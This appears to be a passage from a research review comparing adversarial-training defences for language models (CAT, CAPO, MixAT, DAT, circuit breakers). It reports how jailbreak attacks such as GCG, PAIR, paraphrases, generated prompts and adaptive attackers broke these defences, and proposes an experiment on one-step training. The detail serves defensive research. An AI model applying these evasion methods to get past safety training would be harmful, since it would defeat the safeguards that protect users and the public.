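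Zhang and colleagues retrained CAT and CAPO for comparison, but their retrained CAT did not change GCG's success rate on Llama 2. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. WARDEN has two versions, and its figures are for whichever was more robust.

| Model and method | Attack success, before and with WARDEN | Harmless requests answered, before and with WARDEN |
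|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 10.0 / 5.6 | 100 / 95 |
| Mistral 7B, CAPO | 44.1 / 20.6 | 97.5 / 95 |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 7.5 / 3.9 | 90 / 100 |
| Zephyr 7B, CAPO | 22.6 / 12.1 | 97.5 / 47.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 6.3 / 0.0 | 100 / 65 |

CAPO's result on Mistral is the most convincing, because attack success fell by more than half and the model still answered nearly all harmless requests. On Zephyr with CAPO and on Llama 3, much of the gain may come from over-refusal. With WARDEN's other version, Llama 3 still answered every harmless request, but attack success fell only to 4.5%.

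Zhang and colleagues also applied WARDEN to MixAT, a 2025 method that combines embedding attacks with discrete ones. On Zephyr, GCG never succeeded against MixAT even without WARDEN, while it succeeded on 15% of requests against the released CAT model and 22.5% against the retrained one. Training on some real text closed a gap that embedding attacks alone had left on that model. On Llama 3, GCG succeeded on 12.5% of requests against MixAT, compared with 2.5% and 22.5% against the two copies of CAT, so training runs of the same method can differ more than the methods themselves.

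## Language models: the case that this robustness is overstated

Training on embedding perturbations has worked best against GCG, which appends gibberish to a harmful request but leaves the request unchanged. Sceptics argue that the models are less robust than this success suggests. The perturbations stay close to the original wording, so a model can learn to refuse everything near that wording and still answer the same request when it is reworded.

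### Gaps in the original results

Xhonneux and colleagues reported that CAT stopped most GCG attacks on Mistral 7B but reduced the success rate of PAIR, which rewrites the request, only from 90% to 77.5%.

They also noticed that trained models, including R2D2, tended to refuse even harmless commands but to comply when the same request began with "Could you please". Most of the harmful requests in the training data are commands, so the models had partly learned to refuse a style of phrasing. When they reworded the harmful test requests politely, R2D2 answered 12.5% of them, although GCG never succeeded against it. Among the embedding-trained models, CAT lowered the success rate of polite requests on Mistral from 42.5% to 15%, and only Gemma with CAPO got worse, going from 5% to 10%. The true rates may be higher, because the automated judge missed some harmful answers.

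An attack known for adapting to its target succeeded on every request against the original Phi-3 and on none against the CAT and CAPO versions. This is weaker evidence against the sceptics than it seems, because the group ran the attack with its published commands and did not adapt it to the new defences.

### The re-evaluation of circuit breakers

Circuit breakers, a defence that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, train a model to redirect the hidden activations that lead to harmful answers. In the original tests, an embedding attack with no limit on perturbation size succeeded on only 15.7% of requests against a protected Mistral model and 9.6% against a protected Llama 3. These low rates were suspicious, because Athalye and colleagues list a success rate below 100% under unlimited perturbations as a sign of masked gradients.

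In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) repeated the test with three modest changes. They changed the rule for the gradient steps, started from a meaningful sentence instead of a string of identical letters, and checked the model's answers at 20 points during each attack. The first two changes raised the success rates to 57.2% and 51.7%, and the third raised both to 100%.

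Part of that last jump comes from counting a request as broken if any of 20 answers is harmful, which also gives the automated judge more chances to make a mistake. But when Schwinn and Geisler read 20 answers from each model themselves, they found only one that the judge had wrongly marked as harmful, and other answers to the same request were harmful.

The re-evaluation shows that a poorly chosen gradient attack can make a language model look far more robust than it is, as happens with image classifiers. It doesn't show that CAT or latent training fails, because circuit breakers are trained without a search for harmful perturbations and so are not a form of adversarial training. (Schwinn also helped to develop CAT, a rival defence.) It also doesn't show that circuit breakers are useless. The same attack reached 100% on three undefended models, so its results can't distinguish partial protection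 from none.

### Counting every attack that works

Testing attacks one at a time can hide weaknesses, because different attacks succeed on different requests. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) counts a request as broken if any of seven attacks succeeds, one of which is simply making the request directly. Against the released CAT version of Zephyr, no single attack succeeded on more than 42.5% of requests, but at least one succeeded on 70%.

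Zhang and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 5% against the same released model. Their average covers four attacks but leaves out the three that reword the request, which work best against this model.

MixAT, the defence that Dékány and colleagues propose, trains on such rewordings. Half the time it applies CAT's embedding attack to the plain request $x$, and half the time it applies the attack to a persuasive paraphrase. If $R(x)$ is the set of paraphrases, training on them covers

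$$\{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in R(x),\;\; \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\,\},$$

which is a small ball around each rewording instead of a single ball around the original. The table shows the percentage of 40 harmful requests that at least one attack broke. The last column gives the percentage of harmless requests answered on XSTest, a set of 250 questions designed to detect excessive refusals.

| Model | Original | CAT | Paraphrases only | MixAT | Harmless answered: original / CAT / MixAT |
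|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 100 | 67.5 | 77.5 | 15 | 98.8 / 50.0 / 74.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 90 | 82.5 | 70 | 25 | 98.0 / 48.4 / 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100 | 92.5 | 85 | 15 | 99.2 / 52.4 / 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100 | 82.5 | 100 | 7.5 | 98.8 / 42.0 / 47.2 |

(The CAT column is for models that the group retrained. The paper's text puts MixAT's rate on Zephyr at 12.5%.)

Neither embedding perturbations nor paraphrases gave much protection alone. When training used both but never perturbed the paraphrases, attacks still broke 22.5% of requests on Zephyr and 37.5% on Llama 3, so perturbing the paraphrases helps. MixAT also protected against PAIR, which it doesn't train on. On Llama 3, PAIR succeeded on 2.5% of requests after MixAT, compared with 70% after CAT. Latent training gave inconsistent results. At least one attack broke 40% of requests on a released latent-trained Llama 3, but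 67.5% on a version retrained with the public code.

The main drawback is that MixAT models refused between a quarter and three fifths of the harmless questions. Training Zephyr with MixAT took four hours, compared with six hours and 40 minutes for CAT on the same hardware, but only because MixAT made 300 updates and CAT made 760. Each MixAT update took about one and a half times as long as a CAT update. Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of the training examples reduced the share of requests broken to 7.5% on Zephyr and 15% on Llama 3, but training took nearly eight times as long. These differences are imprecise because the test used only 40 requests. A measured rate of 15% is consistent with a true rate from about 6% to 30%.

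### The gap between training and test requests

MixAT's low attack success rates did not extend to a new attack. In *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) attacked Llama 3 with varied, fluent prompts written by a separate language model. These prompts succeeded on 88% of requests against MixAT and 98% against latent training, while GCG succeeded on 1% and 20%. The attack doesn't optimise its prompts against the target, so a defence can fail even when the attacker hasn't studied it.

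Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, explain this with two averages of the worst-case loss:

$$R_{\text{pop}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\Big[\max_{\delta}L(x+\delta,y)\Big],\qquad R_{\text{emp}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\delta}L(x_i+\delta,y_i).$$

The first formula covers all the ways people might phrase harmful requests, with their natural frequencies $q$. The second covers only the $n$ requests in the training set. A stronger embedding attack gives a better estimate of the maximum in both formulas, but it can't add requests that are missing from the training set. Hu and colleagues think this is why some models refuse a request under an optimised attack but answer the same request when it is written in the past tense or in another language.

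Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), has a separate language model write 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours. It keeps the 16 most effective and applies CAT's attack to their embeddings. Hu and colleagues then tested Llama 3 8B on 100 other harmful requests, with these success rates in per cent:

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random edits | Generated prompts | Any attack | Harmless answered |
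|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 |
| Latent training | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
| DAT without embedding attack | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |

On Qwen2.5 14B, at least one attack broke 93% of requests after CAT, 75% after MixAT and 18% after DAT. The DAT model answered 46.4% of the harmless questions, compared with 54.4% for CAT and 74.8% for the original. (The circuit-breaker model had trained on XSTest, so its high score there means little.)

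DAT's lead comes entirely from the generated prompts, which were produced by the same method as DAT's training prompts. On the other attacks in the table, DAT does about as well as CAT and MixAT. The test requests were new, so the model had not just memorized its training prompts. But the main results don't include past-tense or translated requests, even though failures on such requests motivated the work.

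A theorem in the paper is meant to justify substituting generated prompts for real ones. If the loss never exceeds $M$ in absolute value, and the distribution of generated prompts differs from the real one by at most $\varepsilon$ on average (on a scale from 0 to 1), then the risk on generated prompts is within $2M\varepsilon$ of $R_{\text{pop}}$. With $M=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the two risks could differ by up to 2. Nobody knows $\varepsilon$, and the log-probabilities in CAT's loss have no lower limit, so there may be no suitable $M$.

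The experiments on coverage are more convincing. Increasing the number of training prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 reduced the success rate of generated prompts from 54% to 22%. Training on the 16 least effective prompts gave a success rate of 61%, so the benefit doesn't come just from having more data.

The last row of the table supports embedding attacks. Random edits to the request succeeded 88% of the time without them and never with them. Low-compute perturbations evidently protect against changes that stay close to a training request, but not against unfamiliar wordings.

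Attack success rates from different papers are hard to compare because they evidently depend heavily on how each group runs and judges the attack. Dékány and colleagues found that CAT did not lower PAIR's success rate on Llama 3, which was 67.5% before training and 70% after, whereas Hu and colleagues measured a fall from 30% to 13%. PAIR succeeded against R2D2 on 60% of requests in Xhonneux and colleagues' tests but on 7.5% in Dékány and colleagues'.

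### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a fair test lets attackers adapt their strategy to the defence and use considerable resources. They attacked 12 published defences this way, and none proved robust.

The most direct evidence on embedding and latent training comes from *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026). Its attacker is a language model that learns from the target's answers and needs no access to the weights. The researchers trained it on 60 harmful requests and also tested it on 40 new ones. The table gives the percentage of requests for which at least one of 512 attempts succeeded against versions of Llama 3 8B. The first three columns are for the 60 training requests.

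| Defence | GCG | Best earlier attack | Adapting attack | Adapting attack, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 73 | 73 | 80 |
| CAT | 2 | 42 | 57 | 53 |
| Latent training | 10 | 22 | 55 | 45 |
| Circuit breakers | 0 | 32 | 62 | 72 |

CAT lowers GCG's success rate by 51 percentage points. Most of this apparent protection disappears against the adapting attack, whose success rate falls by 16 points on the training requests and 27 on the new ones.

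The adapting attack's success rates are probably too high, because an attacker that learns from an automated judge also learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. One of the researchers checked a sample of answers by hand and found that the judge had overstated success by as much as 213%, or about threefold. The check covered circuit breakers but not CAT or latent training. It lowered the success rate more for circuit breakers than for undefended models. If the same is true of CAT, CAT protects better than the rates in the table indicate.

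Adaptive tests can also be too narrow. *Latent Fusion Jailbreak*, a 2025 paper on an attack that changes hidden activations, trained five models against its own attack and then recomputed the attack for each trained model. The attack succeeded less often, and most of the improvement came from training on the attack, since training on harmless data alone lowered the success rate only from 94.13% to 85.62%. But the paper did not test the defence against GCG or other latent attacks.

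### The defenders' reply

Defenders can object that an unlimited embedding attack is unrealistic, because someone who uses a model through a website or a paid interface can only send text. Schwinn and Geisler agree that such attacks are unrealistically strong for testing proprietary models. They consider them a realistic threat mostly to models with public weights, but add that the attacks can also serve as a sanity check on claims of robustness. For hosted models, the objection applies to the circuit-breaker result, but not to the results for paraphrases, generated prompts and the adapting attack, which all use ordinary text.

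Their better argument is that partial robustness makes attacks more expensive. If each prompt has a probability $\alpha$ of working, the chance that at least one of $N$ works is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^N .$$

Lowering $\alpha$ from 10% to 0.1% raises the number of prompts needed for a 90% chance of success from 22 to about 2,300. Lüdke and colleagues find that adversarially trained models take more attempts to break. A company that hosts a model can also watch for repeated attempts. OpenAI suspended the account of the researchers behind the adapting attack during early experiments, even though they had been granted access for such testing. A separate detector of harmful content cut the attack's success rate against circuit breakers from 62% to 35% on the training requests.

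However, one round of training can serve many attacks, because the adapting attack remained effective on requests it had not trained on, and often on other models of similar robustness. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can also run the embedding attack on their own computer, where no company can count the attempts.

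## Whether one-step training could collapse in a language model

Most attacks that broke embedding-trained models used reworded requests, which lie outside the set the training attack searches. Catastrophic overfitting is a failure against attacks inside that set, and few studies have tested language models for it.

### Two gaps

Let $A(\delta)$ be the log-probability that a model gives the harmful answer when a perturbation $\delta$ shifts the embeddings of a request, and let $\delta_1$ be the perturbation that a single gradient step produces. The step gap is the amount by which one step falls short of the worst allowed perturbation:

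$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon}A(\delta)\;-\;A(\delta_1).$$

The gap can't be negative, because $\delta_1$ is an allowed perturbation. In image classifiers, the corresponding gap is small early in single-step training and jumps when the network collapses.

The text gap is the difference in effect between the worst allowed perturbation and the worst typed prompt. It can be positive or negative, because neither the set of allowed perturbations nor the set of typed prompts contains the other. A model that refuses a request under every allowed perturbation but answers when the request is rephrased in the past tense has a text gap, though it may have no step gap.

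Nearly all the evidence on language models concerns the text gap. CAT, MixAT and most latent training use eight or more attack steps, so their failures against rewordings are little evidence of what would happen with one step. Schwinn and Geisler's re-evaluation of circuit breakers compared a weak embedding attack with a stronger one, but those models had not been trained against a gradient attack, and the test did not limit perturbations to a set radius.

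### The one-step CAPO experiment

The closest thing to direct evidence is a small experiment that Xhonneux and colleagues describe as preliminary. They retrained Gemma 2B with CAPO, using one attack step equal in length to the attack radius instead of ten shorter steps, and kept every other setting the same. The table shows the results, in per cent, for this model and the group's other versions of Gemma. ARC is a set of school science questions with an easy and a hard part.

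| Version of Gemma 2B | GCG success | MMLU | ARC, easy | ARC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 38.9 | 71.4 | 41.5 |
| CAPO, no perturbation | 67.5 | 38.8 | 80.8 | 52.2 |
| CAPO, ten steps | 17.5 | 37.5 | 68.8 | 37.1 |
| CAPO, one step | 7.5 | 36.4 | 66.8 | 36.5 |

GCG succeeded on 3 of 40 requests after one-step training and 7 of 40 after ten-step training. A difference of four requests is too small to show that one step is better, since the true rates could plausibly be about 2 to 20% for one step and 7 to 33% for ten. After the unperturbed run, GCG succeeded on 27 of 40, and the gap between that and one-step training is far larger than chance would explain. A single gradient step was evidently enough to produce most of the resistance to GCG.

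The one-step model also scored slightly lower on all three knowledge tests, and a difference in perturbation size could explain both results. The ten-step attack on Gemma moves each coordinate of an embedding by 0.001 per step, or at most 0.01 in total. The perturbation must stay within a ball whose radius is 10% of the average embedding's length. If the code follows the published formula, ten steps can reach the edge of this ball only when a typical embedding coordinate is no larger than 0.1, while the single long step always reaches it. One-step training may therefore have used larger perturbations, which made Gemma more robust and less useful in the group's other experiments.

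The experiment gives some evidence against a complete collapse, which would probably have left Gemma about as easy to break as the version trained without perturbations.

But the group reports only GCG for this model, not AutoDAN or PAIR, because running the attacks takes so much computation. It also doesn't report how many harmless requests the model answered. The knowledge tests can't show this, because the group ran them without the chat format in which the model refuses requests. A model that refused everything in conversation could still have produced the last row of the table.

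The most important missing test is a many-step embedding attack at the training radius, which would measure the step gap. The group ran such an attack on its main models and found them more robust than the originals, but its description of the test doesn't mention the one-step model.

### Whether GCG would notice a collapse

GCG uses gradients, so gradient masking might make it fail on a model that is still vulnerable. The 7.5% would then be an example of false robustness.

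The objection is weaker for GCG than for PGD because GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist token swaps, then chooses among them by the true loss. PGD follows the gradient without testing whether another direction would work better. In the version of GCG that He and colleagues ran, the shortlist has 256 tokens for each of ten added positions, and each round tests 128 of the possible swaps, drawn at random.

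If masking made the gradient useless, the shortlist would become a random sample of tokens, and GCG would become a random search that keeps the best candidate, which is slower but can still succeed. Suppose 1% of possible swaps make the harmful answer more likely. A round of 512 random swaps then includes at least one of them with probability $1-0.99^{512}$, or more than 99%. If only 0.1% of swaps help, the probability is still 40% per round, and a full attack has many rounds.

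GCG also does not rely on accurate gradients. Replacing a token usually moves its embedding much further than the training radius, so the gradient predicts the effect of a swap poorly even in an undefended model. The attack therefore tests many candidates.

A gradient can still be worse than a random choice if it steers the shortlist away from the tokens that work. On the ImageNet network that Tramèr and colleagues studied, a random first step did more damage than a gradient step. Checking candidates also doesn't help if the true loss is so flat that no single swap changes it noticeably.

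Random search can beat GCG, as He and colleagues found. Their RandomToken attack replaces all ten added tokens with random ones, up to 500 times, and stops when the model makes a mistake. Against a Qwen2.5 3B sentiment classifier defended by their reduced-compute latent training, it succeeded on 38% of inputs and GCG on 26%, even though GCG tested 1,280 candidates over its ten rounds. He and colleagues suspect that the random suffixes exploited a bias towards one of the two classes. With the same defence on Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 1.4B, GCG did better than random search. The Qwen result is a good reason to run a gradient-free attack alongside GCG, but it isn't evidence of a one-step collapse, because the training attack took eight steps.

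### How the conditions differ from image training

Catastrophic overfitting depends heavily on how training is set up, so its apparent absence from one short run could have several explanations. The table compares that run with the collapses Pan recorded on CIFAR-10.

| Condition | Image runs that collapsed | One-step CAPO on Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation limit | l-infinity, 8/255 per colour value | l-2, 10% of average embedding length per token |
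| Starting point | Random weights | Trained chat model |
| Weights that change | All | Low-rank additions |
| Aim of the attack | Make the correct class less likely | Make one chosen answer more likely |
| Examples per update | 128 | 64 |
| Passes over the data | 19 to 21 before the collapse | 20 in total |
| Weight updates | About 7,300 to 8,000 before the collapse | 360 in total |

The last row gives the best reason to distrust the result. Pan and Yao's benchmark, whose protocol Pan followed, uses batches of 128. With 49,000 training images, that makes 383 updates per epoch, so a collapse at epochs 19 to 21 comes after roughly 7,300 to 8,000 updates. One-step CAPO stopped after 360 updates, about 5% of that number and less than one epoch of the image run, when an image classifier would also have shown no collapse.

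The number of updates is only a rough measure of progress, because the two kinds of training use different optimisers and learning rates. The runs were about equally long in passes over the data, since CAPO trained on only 1,152 examples and repeated each 20 times. If collapse depends on repetition, the run was long enough to be informative, but if it depends on how far the weights have moved from their starting point, the run probably ended too early. The steep part of Pan's collapse took only 75 updates, so a collapse could have happened within CAPO's 360 updates, but a run of that length can't rule out a later one.

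The radius isn't clear evidence for or against collapse. For an image in which every colour value is 0.5, a shift of 8/255 in each value is about 6% of the image's l-2 length, so 10% of an embedding's length is not obviously small. The risk depends on how much the loss bends within the radius, which nobody has reported for a language model trained with one-step attacks. The larger radii in the group's other work, such as 30% for CAT on Gemma, would be riskier.

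The l-2 norm might help a little to prevent collapse. A step proportional to the gradient barely moves coordinates whose gradient is close to zero, and Golgooni and colleagues blamed such coordinates for the collapse in images. But the attack formula that Xhonneux and colleagues give uses the sign of the gradient, which moves these coordinates as far as the others. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also induced a collapse in image classifiers with l-2 perturbations, so the norm doesn't rule one out.

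Low-rank fine-tuning freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices $B$ and $C$, so that the model uses $W+BC$. This restricts the directions in which the weights can change, which may make it harder for the loss to bend. But it doesn't restrict the size of the change, and it still trains many weights. In He and colleagues' version of CAT, low-rank training adjusts about 12 million to 42 million weights, depending on the model. A whole ResNet-18 has about 11 million, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw a collapse in a network with only four filters.

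Aiming the attack at a chosen answer does not by itself prevent collapse. Kurakin and colleagues trained on single steps towards a chosen wrong class, and their network still failed under iterative attacks. CAPO's training data may matter more, because they contain only harmful requests with one standard refusal. An image classifier has to keep ten classes apart under attack, which is difficult, whereas a model trained with CAPO can do well by refusing anything that resembles the training requests. When a robust solution is that easy to find, training is less likely to settle on one that only appears robust.

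CAPO's loss, which penalises overshooting its target, may help too. If the attack suddenly weakened after the model had reached the target, the model would overshoot and the loss would rise, whereas a weaker attack lowers the usual image-classification loss. This protection is incomplete because the model could become less inclined to refuse until it met the target again under the weakened attack, and a stronger attack would then succeed. CAPO's result may not carry over to CAT, which has to preserve ordinary conversation as well as train the model to refuse.

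The data and the loss give some reason to expect CAPO to be safer than FGSM training on images. The norm and the low rank give weaker reasons, and the small number of updates gives none. Theory can't settle the question either, because researchers still disagree about the mechanism in images. *A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting* calls the fundamental cause poorly understood, though it proposes one.

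No direct test seems to have appeared since 2024, though one may exist. Fu and Wang later tested CAT on models including Gemma 2B, but used only text attacks, so their tests can't measure the gap between robustness to one-step and multi-step attacks.

### An experiment that would decide it

The missing experiment would train the same model with one attack step and with ten, and then attack both versions much harder than either attack did in training. A reasonable design would be:

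1. Train Gemma 2B with one-step CAPO, ten-step CAPO and CAPO without perturbations. Make sure that the ten-step attack can reach the edge of the ball, so that both attacks use perturbations of similar size. Repeat the comparison with CAT.
2. Use radii of 5, 10, 20 and 30% of the average embedding length, with at least five random seeds for each.
3. Continue for 8,000 updates and save the weights every 25.
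4. At each save, compute the one-step perturbation and a many-step perturbation for a fixed set of unseen harmful requests. Record the cosine between them and the step gap.
5. At regular intervals, run an embedding attack of 100 or more steps at the training radius, from several random starting points, and judge the answers.
6. Attack the same models with GCG and with a copy of GCG that draws its candidate tokens at random. Give both the same number of candidates.
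7. Count how many harmless requests each model answers in its chat format.

The number of seeds matters because collapse depends partly on chance. If none of five runs collapses, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 45%. With ten runs, that upper limit falls to 26%.

Longer runs also need more data. With batches of 64, the model would see each of the original 1,152 examples 444 times in 8,000 updates and might memorise them. A set of 25,600 harmful requests would keep the number of passes at 20. Running both versions would show whether the number of updates or the number of repetitions matters more.

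Frequent measurements are necessary because the cosine gave only a brief warning of collapse in Pan's image runs. The fourth step also makes it possible to count abnormal examples, a further check that takes almost no extra computation. Here, abnormal examples are the requests on which the one-step attack makes the harmful answer less likely.

The ten-step model is a good but imperfect control because multi-step training can collapse too, so the embedding attack has to take far more than ten steps on both models. To guard against gradient masking inside the ball, the attack should also include perturbations computed on the ten-step model and applied to the one-step model, since these don't depend on the one-step model's gradients.

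Fixing the radius is essential because an unrestricted attack would break both models, making it impossible to tell how they differ. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), a paper on defending language models against jailbreaks and backdoors, 500-step embedding attacks almost always succeeded against every method unless the researchers restricted them.

Even a radius may not restrict the attack enough. The same paper found that successful unrestricted attacks barely changed the length or direction of the embeddings, with cosines very close to 1. Two vectors of equal length with cosine $c$ are $\sqrt{2-2c}$ times that length apart, so a radius of 10% of the length corresponds to a cosine of 0.995. Some of those attacks may therefore have been inside a typical training ball. If a long attack also breaks the ten-step model at the full radius, the comparison needs smaller radii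 or the paper's limits on how many embedding dimensions the attacker controls and how finely the attacker can set them.

The training itself would take little compute. Xhonneux and colleagues report 3.2 seconds per ten-step update for Mistral 7B on one A100 graphics card, so 8,000 updates would take about seven hours. One-step training needs a quarter of the passes and should take less than two hours. Running one-step and ten-step CAPO at four radii with five seeds would need under 200 hours, even on a model larger than Gemma, compared with at least 1,904 hours for the group's original experiments. The text attacks would add a good deal of time, so it would make sense to run them only on selected checkpoints.

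### What each side predicts

If language models behave like image classifiers, the one-step runs should collapse, at least at the larger radii, whereas the one-step and ten-step models should stay close throughout if one step is enough.

| Measurement on the one-step model | Collapse | One step is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the one-step training attack | Stays low or falls | Stays low |
| Cosine between one-step and many-step perturbations | Falls towards zero | Stays near the ten-step model's value |
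| Success of the many-step embedding attack | Jumps towards the level for training without perturbations | Stays near the ten-step model's level |
| Success of text attacks | Rises, with random candidates possibly beating GCG | Stays near the ten-step model's level |

The third row is the test of whether a collapse has happened. A falling cosine alone could mean that several different perturbations work equally well, in which case the step gap would stay small. For the one-step result to count, the model must also answer harmless requests at a normal rate, because a model that refuses everything would pass every other test in the table.

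The results could also be mixed. If the many-step embedding attack succeeds but the text attacks still fail, the collapse matters mainly when attackers have the model's weights. If the collapse occurs only at a radius of 30%, or only after several thousand updates, one-step training could still be safe for short runs at small radii, as long as someone monitors the step gap.

Both models might instead resist the long embedding attack but still answer reworded requests. The text gap would then be the cause of the failure, and more attack steps in training would not help.
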